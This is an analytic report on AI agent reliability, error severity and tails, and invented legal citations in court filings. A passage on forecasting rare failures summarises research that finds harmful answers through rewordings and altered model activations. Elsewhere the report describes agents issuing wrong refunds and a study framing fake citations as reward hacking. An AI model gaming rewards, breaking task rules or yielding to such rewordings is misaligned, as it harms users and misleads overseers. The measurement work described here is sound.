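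These results depend on the model's assumptions. Relative jaggedness persists in the model because new knowledge arrives at random, but Gans acknowledges that developers can also look for failures and train on them. The model has a single line of tasks and uses no data on real systems. It also measures harm by the size of the numerical error, so it doesn't cover cases where a small mistake destroys something valuable. The model is an argument for why average scores can mislead users, but it doesn't estimate how much they do.

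### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tested whether agents have become more dependable as they became more capable. They studied 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7.

The agents took two tests. GAIA has 165 questions that require skills such as browsing the web and working with files. In τ-bench, an agent serves simulated airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

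Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers also tried five rewordings of each task, changed the format of the data, and made tools fail with a probability of 20%. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another model, GPT-4o, searched the records for rule violations, such as a wrong refund or a failure to check a customer's identity.

Their consistency score is

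C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

where *T* is the number of tasks and *pₜ* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded on task *t*. A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Of the two 90% systems compared earlier, system A, whose failures are random, has a long-run score of 0.64, while system B, which always fails on the same tasks, scores 1. The score does not measure quality, since an agent that fails everything also gets 1. It also runs slightly high with only five attempts: an agent whose results were as random as coin flips would average 0.2.

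An agent can be far more likely to succeed at least once in several runs than to succeed in every run. The table shows this gap for an agent whose success rate is the same on every task and whose runs are independent.

| Success rate per run | At least one success in five | Five successes in five | Long-run consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 96.9% | 3.1% | 0 |
| 90% | 99.999% | 59% | 0.64 |
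| 98% | almost 100% | 90.4% | 0.92 |

If an agent succeeds on 90% of attempts, a developer who picks the best of five will almost always get a correct result, but a customer who needs the same job done correctly five times will see at least one failure about 40% of the time.

Accuracy rose considerably over the two years of models, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and almost none on GAIA. Agents remained inconsistent and often failed tasks they had solved in another run. They tended to choose similar kinds of actions on each run but in a different order. The amount of computing they used also varied widely, especially on GAIA, making costs hard to predict.

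Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that this is because they can solve a problem in more ways, so they vary more between runs. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, were generally more reliable than others, but their reliability improved less than their accuracy.

Some weaknesses have shrunk. Most models now recover well when a tool fails or data arrives in a new format, though the study tested only a limited set of faults. The newest models also broke fewer rules, but the most common violation was still a wrong charge or refund.

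Calibration, the match between an agent's stated confidence and its actual success rate, improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. But an agent that succeeds on about 80% of tasks can be well calibrated by reporting 80% confidence every time, which doesn't show which tasks it will fail. Discrimination, the ability to tell likely successes from likely failures, generally improved on the airline tasks. On GAIA it did not improve noticeably, and it got worse in some of the newest models.

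This matters for the users in Gans's model, who benefit from knowing which tasks to avoid. Gans calls that knowledge calibration, but in the Princeton study's terms it also requires discrimination. A firm that sends an agent's least confident work to a person gains little if the agent is as confident in its mistakes as in its correct work.

The study has several limits. With only 26 airline tasks, an agent with a success rate near 90% has a margin of error of roughly ±12 percentage points, so small differences between models on those tasks mean little. On GAIA the margin is about ±5 points. The researchers tried only one agent setup for each test, and others might do better or worse. GPT-4o, which judged the rule violations, is older than most of the models it judged and can make mistakes. The researchers also turned off deliberate randomness where they could, so agents that work best with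 it may be less consistent in practice.

A more basic objection is that reliability needs no separate attention, because a capable enough model will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only when accuracy is nearly perfect, and that current models are far from that on realistic tasks. The objection still has some force under their own formula, in which an agent with an average success rate of *p* has a consistency score of at least (2*p* − 1)². That minimum is zero at a 50% success rate, 0.64 at 90% and 0.96 at 99%.

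Greater accuracy therefore eventually makes models more consistent, provided the tasks stay the same. But users give better models longer and harder work, and small failure rates add up over many tasks. An agent with an independent 99% chance of success on each task has only a 37% chance of completing 100 tasks without a failure.

### How long a task can AI complete reliably?

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that agents can complete, where length is the time a human expert needs. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon is the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR normally runs each one six times.

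Requiring higher reliability shortens the time horizon a great deal. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's time horizons for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours and 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. METR fits a smooth curve to its results, and extending the curve through these two points gives about nine minutes at 90% and half a minute at 99%. The 99% figure is only an illustration. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

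On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its overall success rate was near 50%, so inconsistency between runs accounts for at most a third of the variance. Most of the variance came from uneven ability across tasks that took people similar amounts of time.

Horizons have since grown quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives 50% horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months later. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks. METR has since warned that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks, and its November tests added much longer tasks. It reports that the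 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. Agents have therefore become more dependable on tasks of a given length, though the gap between the two horizons remains.

The trend in time horizons is more certain than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the time it takes horizons to double changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. The horizons themselves could be 2.3 times longer or shorter if the estimates of human working time are consistently off. METR (2026) found a mistake in its own calculations, and fixing it cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

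Human working time is also a poor guide to difficulty for AI on short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for AI hardly rose between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30, but it rose steadily for longer ones. Extending a time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. For the same reason, a manager can't assume a two-minute job is safer to give to AI than a half-hour one.

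Agents do worse on real work than METR's tests might suggest. At OpenAI, they completed 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours, according to Udinmwen. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures from inside OpenAI and Google with METR-style horizons estimated from the models' general capability scores. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are uncertain because the tasks differ and the METR-style horizons are extrapolations. But the gap is consistent with METR's own warning that its tasks are much tidier than most paid work and that agents do worse on messy ones.

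### Which weaknesses have closed?

Short reasoning problems are the clearest example of a weakness that AI models have largely overcome. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* describes 37 tests in which models had to answer without first writing out their reasoning. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of them, compared with four for the earlier GPT-5.5. Astra also did much better than GPT-5.5 on puzzles, questions about cause and effect, and questions about what a person with a false belief would do. Models usually do better when they can reason in writing, which makes these gains more impressive. Failures like Llama-2's soccer mistake are therefore poor evidence about the best current models.

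In the tests described earlier, including the clock-reading test in the *AI Index Report 2026*, leading models still failed many easy visual tasks and did not always repeat a success. They also fell short on real work in Hong's trial.

It is less clear whether the newest models have become better at predicting their own failures. The Princeton study included models only up to mid-2026, before GPT-6 Astra, and the late-2026 tests described here measure success, not whether a user could have anticipated a failure from the model's confidence.

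## How severe are the errors, and is their distribution heavy-tailed?

In a success rate, a misspelled name and a wrong diagnosis each count as one failure. To predict what failures will cost, a firm also needs to know how severe they are and how often the most severe ones occur.

### The tail index

To study a tail, statisticians choose a high threshold *u*, set aside every error below it, and look at how far the remaining errors exceed it. These amounts are the excesses. For a wide range of distributions, the excesses follow nearly the same family of curves once the threshold is high enough. In this family, the generalized Pareto distribution, the chance that an excess is larger than *y* is

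P(S − u > y | S > u) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here *S* is the severity of an error, *σ* sets the typical size of the excesses, and *ξ* is the tail index, which sets the shape of the tail. If *ξ* is positive, the tail is heavy and shrinks like a power of *y*. If *ξ* is zero, the formula becomes the exponential curve e^(−y/σ). If *ξ* is negative, severity has a maximum. The table shows the effect of *ξ* when *σ* is 1.

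| Tail index ξ | Chance of an excess above 1 | Above 5 | Above 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 37% | 0.7% | about 1 in 485 million |
| 0.5 | 44% | 8% | 0.8% |

The three tails look fairly similar just above the threshold but diverge widely further out, where data are scarce. At an index of 1 or more, the theoretical average severity is infinite, so the average severity of a firm's past errors never settles, however many it records.

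A distribution can have an index of zero and still be heavy-tailed. One example is the stretched exponential curve, e^(−(y/s)^β) with *β* below 1, which counts as heavy-tailed because it shrinks more slowly than an ordinary exponential. Large errors are more common under it than under an exponential, but far rarer than under a power law.

### Severity scores for 21 models

*ERRORQUAKE* (Wang, 2026) is the most direct attempt to measure how severe language-model errors are. Wang asked 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, 10,000 factual questions in eight fields, including law, finance and biology. Another language model wrote the questions, some of them designed to tempt a model into inventing an answer.

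Two AI judges scored the severity of each answer's errors from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5, with a third brought in if they disagreed by more than one point. A correct answer scores 0, a wrong middle name 1, and the wrong year for a major event 2. An answer built around a false central claim scores 3, and one that confidently invents a statute or a court case scores 4.

Wang summarized each model's errors with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

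log₁₀ N(m) = a − bm

*N*(*m*) is the number of errors with a severity of at least *m*, and *b* is the slope. When *b* is 1, errors become ten times rarer with each extra point of severity. When *b* is 0.5, they become only about three times rarer, so a larger share of them is severe.

Wang reports that 85 of the 210 possible pairs of the 21 models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different slopes. That count uses human scores. It falls to 31 with the AI judges' scores, and to seven with only the first judge's scores. The human count is also hard to check. Three experts scored 519 answers from 15 models, which form only 105 pairs. Wang also mentions 186,521 human-scored answers, but the appendix cited for them reports results from AI judges.

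Wang's main example shows that comparing models by slope can be misleading. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both got 58.6% of the questions wrong, and Wang's table of severe errors gives both the same rate of errors scoring 3 or more, about 4,260 per million questions. But DeepSeek's slope was 0.66 and Ministral's was 1.12, which suggests that DeepSeek's rare errors were worse. The two slopes describe different parts of the severity scale because the fitting procedure picks a separate starting point for each model, which in the full results was 0.5 for DeepSeek and 2.5 for Ministral.

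Counting severe errors directly is more informative. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-Next-80B were wrong on 61% and 59% of questions, but Llama made 9,750 errors per million that scored 3 or more, while Qwen made 3,252. Wang found 58 pairs of models with similar overall error rates but significantly different rates of these errors, after correcting for the number of comparisons. This is good evidence that models with similar accuracy can make severe errors at different rates, at least on trivia of this kind.

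The evidence that the tails are heavy is much weaker. An ordinary exponential curve was the best fit for only four of the 21 models. A stretched exponential fitted 13 best, and a power law with a cutoff fitted the other four. Wang describes these 17 as decaying more slowly than an exponential. But the scale stops at 4, so an invented court case gets a 4 whether it embarrasses a student or loses a client $10 million. Wang acknowledges that a bounded scale cannot show a heavy tail in the strict sense.

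Near the top of the scale, the published counts do not look like a heavy tail. Averaged over the 21 models, about 121,000 answers per million scored at least 2, about 12,300 scored at least 3, and about 410 scored 4. The count falls by a factor of about ten at the first step and about 30 at the second. An exponential tail would shrink by the same factor at each step, and a heavy tail by smaller and smaller factors. The AI judges may have been reluctant to give the top score, which could explain the steeper second drop.

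The judges also overrated severity lower on the scale. An expert reviewed 340 answers that judges had scored 2 and decided that a third of them deserved 0 or 0.5. Long answers with many caveats were especially likely to be scored too high.

Wang also found that larger models have heavier tails, but this result depends on where the tail begins. With the default starting points, the correlation between model size and slope was −0.56, meaning larger models had a larger share of severe errors. When every model's tail began at 1.5, the correlation was +0.84, meaning the opposite. Wang's explanation is that larger models make fewer moderate errors relative to small ones but a higher share of outright inventions. That may be true, but the result is a poor basis for choosing a model because it reverses with the threshold.

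Wang fitted the formula to errors on easy questions and used it to predict how many errors on hard questions would score 3 or more. The prediction was too low for 17 of the 21 models and roughly right for the other four. A firm that tries AI on easy work first would probably also expect too few severe errors when it moves on to harder work.

### A heavy tail that disappeared

*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily such measurements go wrong. Zhou gave four small open-weight models 30,000 sentence openings each and used Detoxify, an automatic classifier, to rate the toxicity of their continuations from 0 to 1. For the most toxic 5% of continuations, the estimated tail index was between 0.9 and 1.2, which would indicate an extremely heavy tail.

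The scale produced this result. The average score was close to 0.003 for some models, so a score of 0.9 was about 300 times the average and looked like an outlier, even though no score could exceed 1. Zhou replaced each score *s* with its logit, ln(s / (1 − s)), which has no upper or lower limit. A score of 0.003 becomes −5.8, 0.9 becomes 2.2 and 0.999 becomes 6.9. On the logit scale, the index for the top 1% of scores was between −0.18 and 0, so the tails were light.

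This does not prove that toxicity is light-tailed on other scales, because a logarithm compresses large values and can make even a very heavy tail light. For example, a loss that follows a power law in dollars follows an exponential distribution in the logarithm of dollars. The tail index therefore depends on the unit of measurement as well as on the errors. The relevant unit for a firm's survival is money, and neither Wang nor Zhou measured errors in money.

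Small samples caused another false result. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou found that the tail indexes of a model and a version with random noise in its inputs differed by 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. A standard goodness-of-fit test had not detected a problem in the pilot.

A formula for the sample size explains why. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *Δξ* between two models at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs at least this many excesses from each:

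n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + ξ)² / (Δξ)²

Detecting a difference of 0.10 between tails with an index near zero takes an *n* of about 1,570 excesses per model, or about 31,400 prompts if the excesses are the top 5% of results. Zhou also required the two estimates to pass stricter checks, which would detect a true difference of 0.10 only about 46% of the time. Heavier tails require more data. With an index of 0.5, the same formula gives about 71,000 prompts per model.

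Few firms could collect that much data. Suppose a firm grades 10,000 AI tasks, finds 1,000 errors and studies the worst 5% of them. That leaves 50 errors for estimating the index. If the true index is zero, as it is for an exponential tail, the margin of error is about ±0.28. The firm could easily mistake an exponential tail for a moderately heavy one, or the reverse.

Zhou's conclusion that tail shape adds nothing to simpler measures also has limited support. Only one pair of models was similar enough in other respects to compare fairly, and their indexes differed by 0.095, just under the 0.10 cutoff Zhou had set in advance.

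Neither study tested leading models on paid work, so whether errors in AI work are heavy-tailed remains unproven.

### How bad are failures on professional work?

The best grading of error severity on realistic professional work is in an appendix to *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI test with tasks from 44 occupations. Experts compared AI models' work with that of experienced professionals, without knowing which was which. When GPT-5's work lost, other experts rated how bad that work was.

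The most common rating was acceptable but weaker than the human's work. In another 23% of ratings, the second expert disagreed with the first and preferred GPT-5's version. About 29% of ratings were bad or catastrophic, including the roughly 3% that were catastrophic. The catastrophic category covers work that would be harmful or dangerously wrong in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

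These percentages cover only the tasks that GPT-5 lost. Since it won 39% of comparisons, it lost at most 61%, so catastrophic work made up at most about 1.8% of all its deliverables. This assumes that none of its winning work was catastrophic, which nobody checked. Nobody rated the professionals' work this way either, so the figure doesn't show whether GPT-5 produced catastrophic work more often than they did.

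Even a small share of catastrophic errors can cancel the savings from using AI. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that a task costs $361 on average when a professional does it alone, and about $55 less when the professional reviews GPT-5's attempt and redoes the task if the attempt isn't good enough. They acknowledge that this estimate leaves out catastrophic mistakes. If 1.8% of attempts are catastrophic and the reviewer misses one in ten of those, the saving disappears once each missed catastrophe costs about $30,000, or 83 times the $361 cost of the task.

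Newer tests of professional work use much stronger models than GPT-5, which dates from 2025, but they don't grade how severe the errors are. *DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) gave models 130 tasks in healthcare and finance that would take a professional about 14 to 17 hours on average. An attempt passed only if it met every item on an expert's checklist. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, passed on 24.7% of attempts in healthcare and 23.9% in finance. When an attempt had to meet only 90% of the items, its pass rates rose to 62.4% and 58.3%.

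Nearly half of its failures were therefore near misses by the number of checklist items missed, but a near miss can still be disastrous. In one finance task, a fund is about to send its first reports to a new client. Someone has treated a South African share price as rand when the figure is in cents, which inflates the value of one position a hundredfold, from roughly $260,000 to $26 million. There are 20 items on the checklist, including finding this error and recommending that the fund hold the reports until someone corrects it. Finley and colleagues point out that a model could find the error, recommend releasing the reports before it is corrected, and still meet 95% of the checklist.

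*GDP.xlsx* (Garre, Mehta and Chen, 2026) also doesn't measure how severe errors are. It asks 70 questions about complete workbooks and data files, and the best model, Gemini 4 Argon, gave a full answer in 38.3% of attempts. In one failure, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 left three tenancies off a list of upcoming rent changes. They were on a separate tab, where a filter hid one of them. The omission counts as one failed attempt whether it is trivial or spoils a building's valuation. The question writers also started from work on which AI had already failed, so the pass rate doesn't estimate how often AI fails on ordinary spreadsheets.

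### Errors and losses

In simple cases, the loss from an error is its size multiplied by the exposure (the value it can damage):

loss = error × exposure

In the example of the misread share price, mistaking cents for rand multiplies the price by 100, so the position is overstated by 99 times its true value. The same mistake would overstate the $260,000 position by about $25.7 million and a $260 position by $25,740. The overstatement becomes a loss if, for example, investors buy or sell shares in the fund at the wrong price.

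Losses can therefore have a heavy tail even if errors do not. Breiman's lemma makes this precise, and *Simple models for multivariate regular variations and the Hüsler-Reiss Pareto distribution* (2017) gives its conditions. Let *R* be the exposure and *Z* the size of the error, as a share or multiple of the exposure. Suppose that the chance of a very large exposure falls in proportion to *R*^(−α), that *Z* has a much lighter tail, and that the two are independent. Then for large losses *x*,

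P(RZ > x) ≈ E[Z^α] × P(R > x)

The losses have the same power-law exponent *α* as the exposures, which corresponds to a tail index *ξ* of 1/*α*. The errors affect only the constant that multiplies the power law. Halving the size of every error would make large losses rarer but would leave the tail just as heavy.

Suppose a firm's contracts are worth at least $1,000, and the chance that a contract is worth more than *r* dollars is (1,000/*r*)². When AI makes an error, it destroys 10% of the contract's value half the time and 50% the other half. The error is never worse than 50%, so its own tail is as light as possible. The average of *Z*² is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.13, and for losses above $500 the formula is exact:

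P(loss > x) = 0.13 × (1,000/x)²

About one error in 770 costs more than $10,000, and one in 77,000 costs more than $100,000. Each tenfold increase in the loss makes such errors only 100 times rarer, whereas under an exponential tail, errors ten times as costly would soon become too rare to matter.

The assumption of independence is questionable, because a firm may check its largest contracts more carefully, or large contracts may be more complicated and cause more errors. *A Breiman's theorem for conditional dependent random vector* (2024) extends the lemma to some kinds of dependence. In the example, if checking made the chance of an undetected error fall in proportion to the size of the contract, each tenfold increase in the loss would make it 1,000 times rarer instead of 100 times. The tail would be lighter but still heavy. A contract that caps the firm's liability would have a stronger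 effect, because it would limit the loss itself.

Whether real exposures are heavy-tailed depends on the business. The 1,320 tasks in GDPval have a median value of $147, a mean of $391 and a maximum of $32,029. These values are skewed, but they measure the cost of doing the work, not the damage that bad work could cause. A legal memo worth $500 can affect a case worth millions. Data on actual losses are scarce, and court penalties for invented citations are among the few public records.

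Separating errors from exposure helps a firm because it can measure exposure without waiting for a disaster. It can look up the size of its contracts, the number of records an agent can delete, or the largest payment the agent can approve. If a few of these exposures are far larger than the rest, the firm should expect heavy-tailed losses however the model's errors are distributed.

### How much does a clean record prove?

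A system may make severe errors even if the firm using it has never seen one. If the true chance of a severe error is *p* on each of *n* independent tasks, the chance of seeing none is (1 − *p*)^n. The largest *p* that leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing none is about 3/*n* (the rule of three), because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

A firm that has completed 1,000 tasks without a severe error can be 95% confident only that the severe-error rate is below about 0.3%. At that rate, a firm doing 5,000 tasks a year would have about 15 severe errors a year. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 tasks without a severe error.

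| Tasks without a severe error | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 70 | 4.2% |
| 220 | 1.4% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The first two rows match the 70 tasks in GDP.xlsx and the 220 that OpenAI released from GDPval. Tests of this size can measure ordinary performance but cannot rule out severe errors at rates that would worry most businesses.

The rule also assumes that the clean tasks resemble future ones and that someone would have noticed a severe error. If a system always fails on certain tasks and never on others, like system B in the earlier example, running 100 tasks ten times each gives little more evidence than running them once, and the rate of severe errors could still be 3%.

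### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a way to predict rare harmful answers from a limited number of tests. A model may answer the same request differently each time, so a request that produces a safe answer once may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one. The researchers estimated this chance, *p*, for each request in a small test and used the highest values to predict the highest *p* in a much larger set.

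They converted each *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and fitted a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of their rarity. Extending the line gives a forecast for the riskiest request in a larger set. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1% chance. The forecast is then about 5% for the riskiest of 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest of 100,000.

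Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on requests for instructions for making dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer that a problem will probably appear, but not to set an insurance premium. The method also assumes that later requests are the same kind as those tested, which is no longer true when a firm starts giving AI a new type of work.

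Estimating a very small *p* takes many attempts. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used importance sampling to reduce the number. The researchers altered a model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often, then corrected for the change. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to give a certain harmful answer, each occurrence of that answer counts as one hundredth of an occurrence. The resulting estimates were as accurate as those from ordinary testing but took 10 to 20 times fewer attempts.

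Angell and colleagues also showed that a single attempt can be very misleading. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once when each request was tried 10,000 times. Small changes in wording also mattered. For one request, Microsoft's Phi-4 had a less than one in a million chance of giving a harmful answer, but for the worst of 25 rewordings the chance was 19%. The experiments covered only small open-weight models and single answers, not agents doing long tasks. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which most customers of the leading developers don't have.

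Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, avoid that requirement by approaching a rare event in steps. For example, they find the most extreme 10% of answers, generate similar prompts, and find the most extreme 10% of the new answers. After three such steps, they reach an event with a probability of about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000, without waiting for it to happen by chance. They used the method to estimate how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 produce extremely long answers, which waste computing power.

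That study drew its prompts from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and Eshra and colleagues warn that the resulting probabilities do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use. To estimate its own risk with such a method, a firm would need prompts that represent its work and a reliable way to score the severity of each answer.

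## What do invented legal citations show about errors in practice?

An invented citation is a language model's reference to a source that does not exist. Courts are one of the few places where the consequences of these errors become public, because opposing lawyers have a reason to check each other's citations and judges publish their rulings.

### Mata v. Avianca

The first case to attract wide attention was a lawsuit against the airline Avianca. Roberto Mata sued, saying that a metal serving cart had injured his knee on a flight to New York, according to the *Mata v Avianca sanctions order* (2023). When Avianca asked the court to dismiss the suit, Mata's lawyers used ChatGPT to look for earlier decisions that would support their opposition. Their filing cited at least six decisions that did not exist. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database of such incidents, records that the lawyers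 stood by the cases when Avianca and the court questioned them. They also filed supposed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had written too.

In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000 and ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He punished them partly for defending the fake opinions after others had pointed out the problem. He also dismissed Mata's suit. According to the legal news site Above the Law, he did not refer the lawyers for professional discipline.

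Castel attached one of the fake opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling as an example. Westlaw and Lexis, the main American legal databases, then added its full text, with links to the other fake cases it cited. They removed it within days, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

### How a model invents a case

American case citations follow a strict pattern: the names of two parties, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page number, a court and a year. A language model predicts likely text, so after training on many thousands of citations it can fill in every part plausibly, even if no such case exists. The system doesn't check whether the case exists unless it also searches a legal database.

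Invented citations often contain real parts. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives the example of a citation to *In re Grand Jury Subpoenas* whose volume and page number belong to a different case, *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* The invented *Varghese* case also resembles a real 2008 *Varghese* decision against a Chinese pharmaceutical company, though this may be a coincidence. Invented academic references often combine real authors with fictitious titles, according to research that *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reviews.

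Asking models for citations seems to make them invent references more often. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compared several fields and found that legal questions usually had the lowest rate of invented references. When the prompt signaled that citations were expected, the legal rate rose above the academic rate and nearly reached the medical one. Part of the increase came from models citing more. Legal briefs always need citations, so lawyers who use models to write them are normally working under the riskier condition.

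Models also tend to choose a legal conclusion when none of the options fits. In the 5,314 questions of *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026), models read a passage in which a court cites an earlier case, then pick the legal conclusion the court cited it for. In 1,670 of the questions, Demir replaced the correct conclusion with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these." Six general-purpose models still picked a conclusion in 38% to 86% of those questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the lowest rate. It had answered 88% correctly when every question had a right answer, and that score gave little indication of how often it would pick a conclusion when none was correct.

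These rates don't measure errors in everyday legal research, because Demir deliberately chose tempting replacements and used inexpensive models on low reasoning settings. But the results suggest that a model's tone is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna reported an average confidence of 91% in its wrong picks.

Such errors are hard to spot in a fluent brief because a fake citation looks like a real one, and the genuine citations around it make it more believable. In a New York appeal called LeTennier, a lawyer whose papers contained 23 fake citations told the court that 90% of the citations were accurate. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* reports that the court was not impressed. A reader can expose a nonexistent case by looking it up, but has to read a real case to find out whether it supports the argument. Of the 2,203 matters in Charlotin's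 database in October 2026, Demir counts 933 in which someone cited a real authority for something it does not support.

### How many cases have courts found?

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, started the database in April 2025. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that it contained 2,334 decisions by November 23, 2026. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, counted the American decisions involving lawyers in a copy from October 12 and found four from 2023, 14 from 2024, 207 from 2025 and 361 from 2026 up to that date.

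Of the 1,492 American decisions in Vaquill's copy of the database, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Most of the rest involved expert witnesses, judges and prosecutors. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), a separate collection, provisionally attributes 64 of its 100 entries to people representing themselves and 18 to lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear.

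Most of the lawyers who filed invented citations work alone or in small firms. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases up to October 2025, involving 129 firms and government offices. Half were solo practices, another 40% had between two and 25 lawyers, and two were firms with more than 1,000. This does not show that small firms are more careless, because Pfefferkorn did not compare their share of the cases with their share of all court filings.

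It is tempting to read the growth as a rise in the error rate, but the count depends on three things:

D = F × p × c

Here *D* is the number of recorded decisions, *F* is the number of filings people write with AI, *p* is the share of those filings that contain an invented or misused citation, and *c* is the share of those errors that a court notices and discusses. Decisions involving American lawyers rose about fifteenfold between 2024 and 2025. The same rise would occur with no change in *p* if three times as many filings used AI and courts became five times as likely to notice and discuss an error.

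Both *F* and *c* have probably grown. In a survey cited in Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden 'AI Tax' May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025), nearly 70% of lawyers reported using AI for legal research. Judges and opponents also now know what to look for. Nobody knows how many errors pass unnoticed. The database also includes some decisions in which AI use was only alleged. Charlotin notes in the entry for one Missouri case that the court later accepted an audit that attributed the errors to a human source.

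The best available clue to the denominator is *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026), a study of about 2.8 million civil cases in American federal courts. The share of cases brought by people without lawyers rose from 11.3% before ChatGPT's release to 16.9% afterward. Cohen-Sasson also looked for signs of AI writing in complaints these litigants drafted without a court form. Of the newer complaints, 13.9% looked AI-written, after subtracting the share that the method would have flagged before ChatGPT. The complaints that looked AI-written contained more citations than the others, but Cohen-Sasson did not check whether the citations were real.

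UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* reports more than 220 federal cases with AI errors in the first quarter of 2026. Federal courts received an average of about 37,800 new civil cases per quarter in the years after ChatGPT's release, excluding prisoner petitions, so that is roughly one case with AI errors for every 170 new cases. The comparison is rough because some of the 220 may not be civil cases, and it doesn't give an error rate per filing because one case can involve dozens of filings. It also leaves out errors that no court noticed.

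### Are the numbers falling?

The database has 462 decisions from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 from the fourth up to November 23. Robert reports that Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the decline and does not consider the total number of cases high.

The decline may not be real, because Charlotin often finds decisions long after courts issue them. The database contained 712 decisions at the end of December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Subtracting the 2026 decisions from the November total leaves 944 from earlier years, so the count for those years has since grown by about a third. If the count for the third quarter of 2026 grew by the same proportion, it would reach about 500, above the first quarter's current figure. The delay may be shorter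 now, since the database was less than a year old at the end of 2025, but the counts for the latest quarters will almost certainly rise.

### How often do the tools get citations wrong?

In 2025, Varun Magesh and colleagues published the best-known test of commercial legal research tools. These tools search a collection of real legal sources before writing an answer. They still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries, compared with at least 58% for general-purpose models in an earlier study, according to Demir. The companies have since updated their products, so the figures do not describe what lawyers use now.

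Newer evidence on commercial tools is mixed. In the law-student trial described earlier, work done with Vincent AI, which also looks up sources, had about as many inventions as work done without AI. But tools sold to lawyers still appear in court records. In an April 2026 ruling, a federal appeals court said a lawyer had admitted using CoCounsel, a Westlaw product, and warned that the risk remains with tools from trusted companies. Vaquill found that about 30 to 40 of the American decisions involving lawyers name a legal product, while about 57 name ChatGPT or another GPT model. Most decisions name no tool. These numbers cannot show which tools are safer without data on how much lawyers use each one.

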